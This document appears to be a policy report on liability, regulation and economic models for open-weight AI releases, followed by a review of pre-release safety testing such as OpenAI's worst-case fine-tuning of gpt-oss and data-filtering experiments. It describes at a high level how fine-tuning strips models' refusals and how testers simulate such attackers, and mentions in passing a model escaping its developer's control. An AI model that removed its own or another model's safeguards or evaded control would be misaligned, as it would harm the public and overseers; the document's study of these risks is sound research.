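Courts have dealt with removable safety features on machines for decades. In 1980 New York's highest court ruled for the maker of a plastic-moulding machine whose buyer had cut a hole in the safety gate. In 1986 it allowed a claim over a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the maker had deliberately designed the forklift to work without it. A developer would compare its model's refusals to the gate, since it never wanted anyone to remove them. Patients harmed by a modified model would compare them to the forklift's guard, because developers publish weights so that people can change the model, and the same fine-tuning that teaches it medical vocabulary can remove its refusals.

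Many states also require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The patients could argue that the developer should have filtered hazardous material out of the training data, which need not add much to the cost. This argument is promising when a model has helped someone make a pathogen. It is weaker for hacking, because a model that can't analyze software flaws can't help the hospitals' own staff fix them. The patients might instead propose access through an API, but if that counts as an alternative design, a court could find every capable open-weight model defective, and courts are usually reluctant to condemn a whole category of product.

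### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability also applies to a few uncommon activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain highly dangerous even when everyone involved is careful. This route avoids the argument over products. The law professor Gabriel Weil is the best-known advocate of applying it to advanced AI. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a rule based on reasonable care would leave the public to bear the remaining risk.

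That argument works better for a model that escapes its developer's control than for the hospital attack, which happened because two people misused the model. Under the doctrine, courts ask whether serious danger would remain even if everyone took care. They have refused to treat handgun sales as abnormally dangerous for much the same reason, since the danger lies mainly in what buyers do with the guns. Whether the activity is common depends on whether a court describes it as using AI, which more than a billion people do, or as publishing the weights of a model that can hack into a hospital, which very few companies do.

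Ramakrishnan's point about benefits to others is strongest here. A developer that gives its model away captures little of the value it creates, yet under strict liability it would pay for all the harm, so it might withhold a model that does the public more good than harm. Weil's side can reply that victims should not have to subsidise those benefits, and that negligence is hard to prove when only the developer understands how the model was built.

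### The European Union's new directive

The new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software whether a company sells it on a disc, offers it for download or runs it in the cloud, and it treats the developer of an AI system as the manufacturer. The 1985 rules still apply to products placed on the market before the new ones began to apply. They therefore cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, unless a later version or a substantial modification counts as a new product.

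Claimants don't have to prove negligence, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim under it, so if the attack had happened in Europe, the patients could have sought their $40 million, but the hospital group could not have used the directive to recover any of its $260 million.

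The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A university that publishes a model and earns nothing from it is therefore exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away the weights and sells API access to the same model. Software falls under the directive if the supplier charges for it, or receives personal data in return and uses the data for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. The company charges nothing for the download, but a court might treat it as advertising for the paid service, and therefore as commercial activity. The model could also fail to qualify as free and open-source if its licence restricts who may use it.

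If the exemption doesn't apply, the developer can argue that the model was not defective when it left the developer's control. The patients would answer that the model's refusals were removable from the start. It is uncertain who would win, because the directive mainly concerns products that fail their users, and this model did what the criminal using it wanted. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer, but a hobbyist who posts a modified model for free is not acting commercially. The patients might have a better claim against the maker of the hospitals' software, since poor cybersecurity can make a product defective.

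The rules are much clearer when a company builds an open model into a product it sells. Suppose a French firm puts free weights from a university into a medical app, and the app gives a patient dangerous advice because the model is defective. The firm is liable for the defect as the app's manufacturer, but the university is not. The exemption for non-commercial publishers protects the university, but the patient can still sue the firm, which gives the firm a strong reason to test the models it downloads. If the model came from a commercial developer, the patient could sue that developer too.

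Claimants whose losses fall outside the directive, such as the hospital group, must rely on national law and usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a developer's fault and what its system did. According to Kierans and colleagues, the Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 and later formally withdrew it. The hospital group would therefore face different rules in each country.

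### What a licence can and cannot disclaim

Nearly every open licence provides the software without a warranty and excludes its authors' liability. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024) points out that American courts have usually allowed software companies to limit their liability this way, but seldom let makers of physical consumer goods do so. Such a clause could protect the developer if a business downloaded a model and lost money because the model worked badly.

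The licence's disclaimer would not protect the developer from the patients, who never accepted the licence. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) explains that these disclaimers bind only licensees, and may not even bind people who use an online service built on the model. The disclaimers don't normally require a licensee to reimburse the developer if someone else sues. Even between the developer and a licensee, many common-law jurisdictions refuse to enforce them for gross negligence or fraud, and Quebec doesn't allow anyone to disclaim liability for bodily injury. The EU directive prohibits manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, warns that licence terms lose much of their practical force early in AI injury cases.

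A licence can still shift costs between businesses. Williams and colleagues note that a contract between an upstream and a downstream developer can affect which of them bears the liability risk. A bank that fine-tunes the model might agree to cover any claims that result. The hobbyist could accept the same clause by clicking a download button, but he wouldn't have the money to cover the claims.

Open licences also generally don't let developers withdraw permission to use a model. Gagnon and colleagues give the example of WizardLM 2, which Microsoft published under an open licence and then deleted because it had not completed toxicity testing. By then people had downloaded and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not revoke their right to use it. Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that would let a developer require an update, add restrictions or end permission. The terms would be the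 same for everyone, and in their example users would have 30 days to comply. Using such a licence might persuade a court that the developer was still trying to limit harm. It would help with companies that follow their licences, but a criminal would ignore the notice.

### What the developer would actually pay

If the patients win, how much the developer owes depends heavily on how the state divides responsibility among defendants. Assume that $25 million of their losses are economic, such as medical bills and lost wages, and $15 million are for pain and suffering. The jury assigns the developer 20% of the fault. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes 20% of $40 million, or $8 million. In California, a court can make a defendant pay all the economic losses but only its share of the rest. The developer would owe $25 million plus 20% of $15 million, or $28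 million, because neither the hobbyist nor the criminal can pay.

*Responsibility follows control* proposes dividing fault according to control. This would probably keep the developer's share small, because users would answer for deliberate misuse. But under California's rule, a developer with a small share of the fault can still owe large damages.

A company also can't pay more than it has. Under either rule, a start-up with $5 million would go bankrupt and pay nothing for harm beyond that sum. A large company such as Google would pay in full. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore greatest for the developers with the most assets, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

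Insurance normally makes such risks manageable, but insurers have become wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A developer whose insurer adds one must buy specialist cover or pay any judgment itself. The specialist insurer may insist on testing that no law requires. If the developer is uninsured, the patients may also go uncompensated, because a small company may not have enough money to pay them.

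Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American plaintiff must first persuade a court that it has authority over them. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that a worker could not sue a British manufacturer in New Jersey over an injury from its machine, because the company had not directed its business at that state. A developer that only posts weights for the whole world could make the same argument, but it would be harder for one that sells API access to Americans. A plaintiff who won would still need to find the developer's assets in the United States or persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, which Chinese courts have seldom done. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive court papers, but this wouldn't give plaintiffs any assets to collect. American developers therefore face more legal risk in American courts than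 their Chinese competitors do. So do companies in the United States and Europe that build Chinese models into their products, because victims can more easily sue them and collect damages.

### Protection for developers that test

Several proposals would give a safe harbour, meaning full or partial protection from lawsuits, to developers that test their models. Garcia and colleagues, writing for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, propose voluntary certification for open models. A developer that passed the tests before release would have met its duty of care and would face only the lenient rules that apply to ordinary software. A developer that declined certification would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable harm. In the hospital case, certification would greatly affect the developer's liability, because removing refusals by fine-tuning is plainly foreseeable.

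*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would protect developers that join its system from tort claims over misuse by users. They would remain liable under statutes such as consumer protection law, and for harm caused by an internal model that escapes. As a weaker alternative, courts could presume that a participating developer was not at fault unless plaintiffs prove otherwise. Kierans and colleagues suggest limiting damages for developers that get certified, so victims would still recover something.

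Safe harbours make costs more predictable and give companies a reason to test, but they risk protecting developers who have passed only an easy test. Testing only the original model would reveal little about the hobbyist's version, so the tests would have to include attempts to remove the safeguards. Full protection would also leave the patients able to sue only the hobbyist and the criminal. The presumption is fairer to them because they could still win against the developer by showing, for example, that it had hidden a bad result from the certifier.

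### Are open publishers already more exposed than closed ones?

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that uncertain liability puts open developers at a disadvantage. Closed developers control who uses their models and can respond to misuse, so they can more easily show that they acted reasonably. Courts may also measure reasonable care by the practices of closed companies, which open developers can't follow after release. The article adds that several states, including California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont, have sought to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification by others. The risk to open developers also grows over time, because old weights stay in circulation and any copy could lead to a claim years later.

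So far, however, the lawsuits have mostly been against closed services. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve coordinated cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in a single week in October 2026. A closed provider deals directly with the person who is harmed, keeps records that can show what it knew, and could have intervened, all of which helps plaintiffs prove that it should have prevented the harm.

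The lack of similar cases against open-weight developers doesn't prove that they are safe from liability. ChatGPT has far more users than any single open model, and OpenAI has more money to pay damages. A victim may also never learn that a criminal used an open model, because no company has a record of the conversation. But plaintiffs also face legal obstacles, because an open-weight developer can blame the people who modified and misused its model, argue that other models would have served the same purpose, and in Europe sometimes invoke the open-source exemption.

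For everyday harms such as bad advice to a vulnerable user, closed developers are therefore more exposed under existing law. For a rare disaster like the hospital attack, an open-weight developer might be more exposed, because a jury could treat publication as an irreversible choice to give up every later precaution. Whether that outweighs the developer's stronger arguments about causation is unclear, because no such cases have been decided. AI Frontiers is more convincing about how uncertain open developers' liability is than about how large it is. The uncertainty also makes it hard for a small developer to get insurance, since nobody knows how to price the claims.

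## What formal models predict about the decision to publish weights

The following example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars. Publishing a new model's weights is worth 50 to its developer, and offering the model only through an API is worth 45, so the developer publishes. If a law requires a safety test that costs 2 either way, publishing is still better, at 48 to 43. If the developer also expects lawsuits to cost 10 with public weights and 3 without, keeping the model closed is better, at 40 to 38. But the developer could instead publish a smaller model that falls below the legal threshold. That model is worth only 41 but avoids both costs, so publishing it is the best option.

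| | Publish the full model | Keep the full model closed | Publish a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50 | 45 | 41 |
| Testing | 48 | 43 | 41 |
| Testing and liability | 38 | 40 | 41 |

What decides the outcome is the difference in cost between the options, not the level of the cost. The developer prefers publishing the full model to keeping it closed as long as

value if open − value if closed > cost if open − cost if closed

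The left side is 5. Testing adds nothing to the right side, however expensive it is, while liability adds 7. The size of the testing cost matters only when the developer compares publishing with an option that avoids that cost. If the test cost 10 and there were no liability, the developer would still prefer publishing the full model to keeping it closed, but it would do better with the smaller model. If lawsuits cost closed developers more than open ones, as they may for everyday harms, liability would favour publication.

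Economists have built models of where such values come from and how they change when other companies respond.

### A penalty for staying closed

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a scale from 0 to 1. A tightly controlled API is close to 0, and a model with every component public and no restrictions on use is at 1. A regulator first announces a threshold. A general developer, the "generalist", then chooses how open to make its model and pays a penalty if the model is less open than the threshold. Another company, the "specialist", fine-tunes that model for a particular use. The EU's exemption for smaller open-source models works roughly like this penalty, since it spares their providers paperwork that closed providers must do.

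The two companies' payoffs are:

generalist: (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, where p applies only if ω < θ

specialist: (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

Here ω is openness, θ the threshold and p the penalty. The model's performance is α₀ before fine-tuning and α₁ afterwards, and revenue equals α₁. The generalist's share of revenue from a closed model is δ. As the generalist opens the model, it gives up that share and gains reputation (ε) instead. It also pays more to document the release and manage its risks (α₀ω), but less to run the model for users, because the operating cost (c) moves to the specialist. Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper, so the specialist improves the model more.

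In one example, a model has a starting performance of 1, a revenue share of 0.5, a reputation gain of 0.1, an operating cost of 0.01 and an openness threshold of 0.5. If the generalist keeps the model closed, the specialist can hardly improve it, and the generalist earns 0.5 − 0.01 − p, or 0.49 − p, where p is the penalty for missing the threshold. If the generalist opens the model just enough to meet the threshold, the specialist raises performance to about 1.19. The generalist then receives 0.36 in revenue and reputation but spends 0.51, for a payoff of about −0.15. It never complies, because withdrawing the model would give it a payoff of 0. If the penalty is below 0.49, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays, which is a pure loss to the industry because the model becomes no more open. It withdraws the model if the penalty is above 0.49.

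That calculation holds the revenue share fixed, whereas Qiu and colleagues let the companies renegotiate it once they know the rule. The penalty shifts the bargain in the generalist's favour. If the generalist's share of closed revenue rose to 1, it would open the model once the penalty exceeded about 0.88. Meeting the threshold would earn it 0.11, compared with 0.49 under no rule, while the specialist's payoff would rise from 0.49 to 0.53.

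Both companies can gain from the rule when the starting model is weak. In one of the paper's examples, performance starts at 0.1, and with no rule the generalist keeps the model closed and each company earns about 0.048. A threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05 lead the generalist to open the model. The specialist then raises performance to 0.27, and the payoffs rise to 0.058 for the generalist and 0.109 for the specialist. This bargain gives the generalist a 97% share of closed revenue. Without the penalty, the specialist could not safely accept these terms, because the generalist would earn 0.092 by closing the model instead.

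The paper's third proposition gives the penalty at which the generalist is indifferent between closing the model and meeting the threshold:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

The model stays closed if the penalty is smaller. The discussion of the graph puts compliance "below the indifference curve", which sounds like the opposite. The two statements agree if the graph has the penalty on the horizontal axis and the threshold on the vertical one, because a point below the curve then combines a modest threshold with a penalty large enough to enforce it. Larger penalties therefore encourage openness, and higher thresholds discourage it. The formula is approximate because it assumes the specialist reaches the same performance with a closed model as with an open one. In the worked case with a fixed share, the formula gives a penalty of 0.73, while comparing the two payoffs directly gives 0.64. The generalist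 would withdraw before the penalty reached either figure.

### A cost for publishing

Qiu and colleagues model a penalty on closed release. Liability that weighs more heavily on published weights penalises open release instead, as does a duty to build in safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues did not examine this kind of penalty, but their payoff functions can also be used to show its effect.

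Suppose starting performance is 0.1, the revenue share is fixed at 0.5, and the reputation gain is also 0.5. With no rule, the generalist opens the model completely and earns 0.20, compared with 0.05 if it stays closed. If a rule imposes a cost on every model with an openness of 0.5 or more, the generalist can avoid it by stopping just below 0.5, where it earns 0.09. It will do so if the cost exceeds about 0.11. If an openness of 0.5 represents publishing the weights, stopping below it might mean offering fine-tuning through an API. When the generalist stops below 0.5, the specialist raises performance to 0.29 instead of 0.60, and its payoff falls from 0.34 to 0.14.

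The generalist never withdraws in this case, because it can always close the model and avoid the penalty. Penalties on open release affect only developers that would otherwise have published the weights, and mainly lead them to release the model in a more restricted form. Penalties on closed release, however, can drive a model off the market. With a reputation gain of 0.1, the value in most of the paper's examples, this generalist would have kept the model closed even without the penalty.

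For the same reason, the formal model predicts that developers will keep strong AI models closed even without regulation. Google fits this prediction, since it publishes Gemma and keeps Gemini closed. Moonshot and DeepSeek do not fit it as well, since they publish their best models. A generalist with a starting performance of 1 and half the closed revenue would open its model completely only if the gain in reputation were worth nearly as much as the revenue. Chinese developers may value reputation that highly, or they may earn money from open models in ways the payoff functions do not include.

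### Competition can change openness too

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a developer that chooses how open to make its AI model and charges a fee for running it, as Alibaba does when it publishes Qwen and sells hosting for it. A customer adapts the AI model to its own product. In a second period, a rival arrives with another AI model, and the customer decides whether to switch.

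Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But published tools and technical details also make it easier to move to the rival. Experience encourages the customer to stay, because knowing a model's quirks lowers the cost of adapting it further. The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning effect is. If it is weak, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If it is stronger, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If it is stronger still, a customer that uses the model heavily will stay anyway, so the developer cuts its fee and becomes more open again, though not completely. In one of the paper's illustrations, the strategy changes at learning strengths of about 0.19 and 0.24.

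A developer can therefore become less open for purely commercial reasons, and the effect of a safety rule depends on how close the developer already was to doing so. In the same illustration, openness runs from 0 to 1.5. At a learning strength of 0.18, the developer earns 7.81 with full openness and 7.66 with restricted openness. A liability cost of 0.2 on the fully open version, less than 3% of its profit, would cut openness from 1.5 to 0.29. A developer whose customers learn nothing from experience would stay fully open at that cost, and would become less open only if the cost exceeded about 1.9.

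Xu and colleagues also examine a law that requires full openness, and find what they call an openness trap. At a learning strength of 0.26, the developer would charge a low fee of 0.5 without the law, to build up the customer's experience. Under the law it can't keep the customer, so it raises its first-period fee to 2.5. The customer's first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, even though the model is more open. Later adaptation improves, but total welfare drops by about 3%. In this illustration, welfare falls only at learning strengths between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the analysis covers.

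No law in force requires full openness, but the mechanism may apply to disclosure rules. Technical information that a developer must publish can help its rivals, while information it gives a regulator in confidence does not necessarily help them. The model leaves out compliance costs and any safety benefits of such rules.

### Rules for fine-tuners alone

How safe a model is when it reaches users can also depend on which company a rule places duties on. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) again models a generalist and a specialist who share revenue, but here they invest in safety rather than choosing openness. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

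With no rule and an equal split of revenue, the generalist brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. A law could require the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach 0.49, which is slightly below the level the product already meets. The generalist would then know that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if the generalist invests nothing. If the split stays equal, the generalist stops investing in safety and earns 0.245. The specialist makes the whole investment for almost no profit and stops at the legal minimum, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

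A weaker floor can reduce safety further. With a floor of 0.38, the generalist still gains by investing nothing, and safety falls to 0.38. A floor of 0.3 has no effect, because the generalist would earn less than before if it invested nothing. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over how to split the revenue. With a floor of 0.49, the generalist then takes 88% of the revenue and invests a little less than before, and safety is again 0.49. They prove that, in this simple version, there is always some weak floor on the specialist alone that backfires, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue.

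Setting floors for both companies works much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than with no rule. Both companies wanted to invest this much, but without a law neither could trust the other to do it.

The result supports placing some duties on the original developer, as Williams and colleagues recommend. It is less informative about published weights, because Laufer and colleagues assume that a specialist can only add safety. Their formal model therefore excludes a hobbyist who removes an AI model's refusals. The generalist can abandon the product if a rule makes it unprofitable, but it does not choose whether to publish the weights.

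The backfiring effect also depends on how one models the companies. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) does not find the effect in a model where several companies compete downstream and more training data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. In this model, minimum standards raise safety whether they apply upstream or downstream, though strict ones can lead the original provider to leave the market. The provider may invest too little in safety because its fees don't capture the whole benefit.

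Tsoy first assumes that only the downstream companies bear the cost of accidents, then makes the provider liable and finds similar results, because access fees adjust. This understates the burden liability would place on an open-weight developer, which charges nothing for downloads and so has no fee to raise. The developer could charge more for its own hosting, but users can run the weights elsewhere. Tsoy's model also covers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, not catastrophes.

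### Liability when the developer can't pay

The legal economist Steven Shavell worked out the basic theory of liability and regulation in the 1980s, using examples such as power plants. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), he considers people and companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care and engage too readily in dangerous activities.

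Suppose publishing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce expected harm by $5 million, five times its cost. But a start-up with only $30 million to pay in damages would save just $150,000 in expected payments, so it would skip the safeguard. It would then publish the model for any profit above $300,000, although the expected harm is $10 million.

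In some of these cases, negligence gives developers a stronger incentive than strict liability to buy the safeguard. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save a developer with $150 million only $750,000, which is less than it costs. Under negligence, if courts regard the safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing after an accident. The same developer would then buy it, because doing so saves its whole expected payment of $1.5 million. The start-up with $30 million would still skip it. But negligence discourages publication less than strict liability does, because a careful developer doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

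Insurance can help, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward losses that the person with $30,000 would never have had to pay. If such a company buys cover, the effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the company is. This may be easier in one respect with an open-weight developer, because the insurer can test the same file that everyone else will download, though it can't observe what users later do with that file.

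An earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), adds the possibility that victims never sue. A developer then chooses its level of care as if the harm were

chance of a lawsuit × the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets

A start-up with $30 million can't pay more than that, even if it causes $1 billion in harm. If it has a one-in-five chance of being sued, its expected liability is only $6 million. A regulator avoids this problem by requiring precautions in advance. But in Shavell's model, the regulator can't observe how dangerous each company is, so it must set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

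Regulation works better than liability when companies have few assets, when victims seldom sue, or when companies pose similar risks. In many cases the best policy combines the two, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If limited assets and a lack of lawsuits weaken liability too much, it adds nothing, and regulation alone is best. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) also compares administrative costs, since a regulator must deal with every company, while courts deal only with companies that are sued.

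For open weights, this theory favours safety rules before publication, at least for severe harms, because victims may be unable to trace them and start-ups may be unable to pay for them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that only regulation can enforce compliance before a release, and it treats liability as a complement. But models differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and developers often know more about their own models than a regulator does, so a single standard could keep harmless models from the public. Lawmakers try to reduce this risk by applying rules only to models above a compute or capability threshold.

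### Benefits the publisher can't charge for

Shavell's basic models compare the cost of care with the harm it prevents. They leave out the benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, and Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because of those benefits.

In the opening example, suppose that publishing the full model would also give the public benefits worth 20, compared with 5 for the closed version and 10 for the smaller model. Counting everyone's gains and losses, publishing the full model is worth 58, the closed version 45 and the smaller model 51. The developer still publishes the smaller model because it considers only its own payoffs, which are 38, 40 and 41 respectively.

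The opposite error is also possible. Suppose open publication causes expected harm of 40 rather than 10, and the developer pays for none of it. The developer publishes because publication is worth 48 to it and keeping the model closed is worth 43. But publication is worth only 28 to society, while the closed model is still worth 45. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes both errors. A laboratory might keep a model closed to protect its subscription income even though restriction doesn't improve security, or publish a dangerous model to undercut a competitor while others bear the harm from misuse.

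Limiting damages is one way to account for a model's benefits to others. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict but capped liability for AI catastrophes, partly to keep insurance affordable, since frontier AI may benefit people who don't pay for it. If a cap reduced the developer's expected liability for open publication from 10 to 6, the full open model would be worth 42 to the developer, which would then publish it. The cap would make no difference to a start-up whose assets were already below it. It would also be the same for models with large public benefits as for those with few.

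### The value of a delay

Developers can also respond to a rule by publishing later, and Commey estimates when a delay protects anyone. During the delay, selected defenders use the model to strengthen their systems. They gain a head start only if they finish before attackers obtain an equally useful model elsewhere, and before the public release. The chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

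where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. With Commey's illustrative values, defenders need about five months on average and attackers just over a year. A two-month delay then succeeds about 32% of the time, and a one-year delay about 70%. If attackers need only three months and defenders two years, even a one-year delay succeeds just 11% of the time. When comparable open models are already available, a compulsory delay may cost the developer sales and protect almost nobody.

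Commey's full model compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards were best in 44%, a head start in 31% and controlled access in 18%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change with the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones.

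### What the models do not measure

None of these models estimates how many releases a real rule would prevent or displace. Their numbers are assumptions that show how an effect could work and sometimes its direction. Qiu and colleagues have no data on what reputation is worth to a developer, and they treat openness as generally beneficial, leaving safety risks for future work. Xu and colleagues model a foreign competitor as another supplier, so it can't gain an advantage from being beyond the law's reach.

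Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that matter for the public interest, including how long attackers and defenders need to find a substitute, how many attackers could act only because weights are public, and how often a closed model's safeguards block legitimate security work. The AISI figures on how far open models trail closed ones don't measure these quantities, because a model's release date is weak evidence of when a particular hospital or criminal group can use it.

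Predicting a developer's choice requires knowing how much more it would earn by publishing the weights than by keeping them closed, and how much more liability it expects if it publishes. Companies seldom reveal the difference in earnings. An insurer could in principle estimate the added liability by quoting premiums for open and closed versions of the same model, but courts have not yet decided any cases on modified open weights, so the insurer would have little basis for setting the two premiums apart.

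## Experiments on testing a model before its weights are published

Safety testers have to estimate what an open-weight model could do after other people modify it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way in 2025, and the model stayed below the company's own danger threshold. British and American government testers have since found that newer open models are much better at hacking and that the models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers. None of these tests stopped a release, though some models came out later than planned or in a changed form.

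### The worst realistic version

Developers of open models have usually reported how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this rate describes only the version the developer released. Other versions soon follow, and Casper and colleagues put the number of text models altered specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, mention hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone.

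According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make an attack more expensive. Testers therefore have to assume a budget for the attacker. An attacker with no budget can only use the model as released, while one with an unlimited budget could train a new model without it. The realistic worst case lies between these two, and the budget testers choose can determine whether a model passes.

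Removing a model's refusals exposes abilities it already has, and further training can add new ones, so a thorough test has to measure both effects.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve gpt-oss-120b but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they made a version that complied with nearly all unsafe requests, and trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They compared these with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

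The threshold for danger was the "High" level in OpenAI's own risk framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even the modified versions stayed below High in both fields.

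In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, every model scored below 42%, the median score for scientists with PhDs. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its own tests and found that the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison.

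The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. On professional-level challenges the modified model came within three percentage points of o3, and no model completed any of OpenAI's five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. The next generation of models could therefore do much better at hacking just by being more competent in general.

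SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method. They read an early draft and unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a test built on laboratory procedures that had never appeared online. The decision to publish remained with OpenAI.

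OpenAI had postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing, and it published the weights on August 5, at most five weeks later. Partway through the testing, Alibaba and Moonshot published new open models that did about as well on the biology tests as the modified gpt-oss. OpenAI added them to the comparison, which made the test easier to pass, and concluded that its own model would not significantly advance what open models could do. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its model against a baseline that shifts as other developers release models, under an internal framework and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

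The comparison was biased in both directions. The researchers modified only their own model, which exaggerates how much it added beyond other open models. But for biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what a determined user might get from the public version. If most attackers could not get that far with o3, the comparison understates how much gpt-oss gave them. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might achieve more.

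### Can a developer make a model safer to modify?

A developer that expects its model to fail testing could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about hazardous biology. A program flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. A milder filter used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

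The filtered models contained little knowledge of the hazardous topics and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They remained resistant to relearning the material after the researchers trained them for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. Defences that developers add after the main training had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

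The result is promising but limited. The models were originally trained on 550 billion tokens, so the simulated attack was only about 0.05% as large, and an attacker with a million dollars could run a much larger one. The models were also small. By the standard formula, training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the compute for gpt-oss-120b. A filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested other defences that help with this, but all of them failed when an attacker both supplied documents and trained the model further.

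OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed hazardous biology from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. Casper and colleagues take the two studies to mean that filtering can work, depending on how a developer does it. It seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for behaviour such as refusing requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

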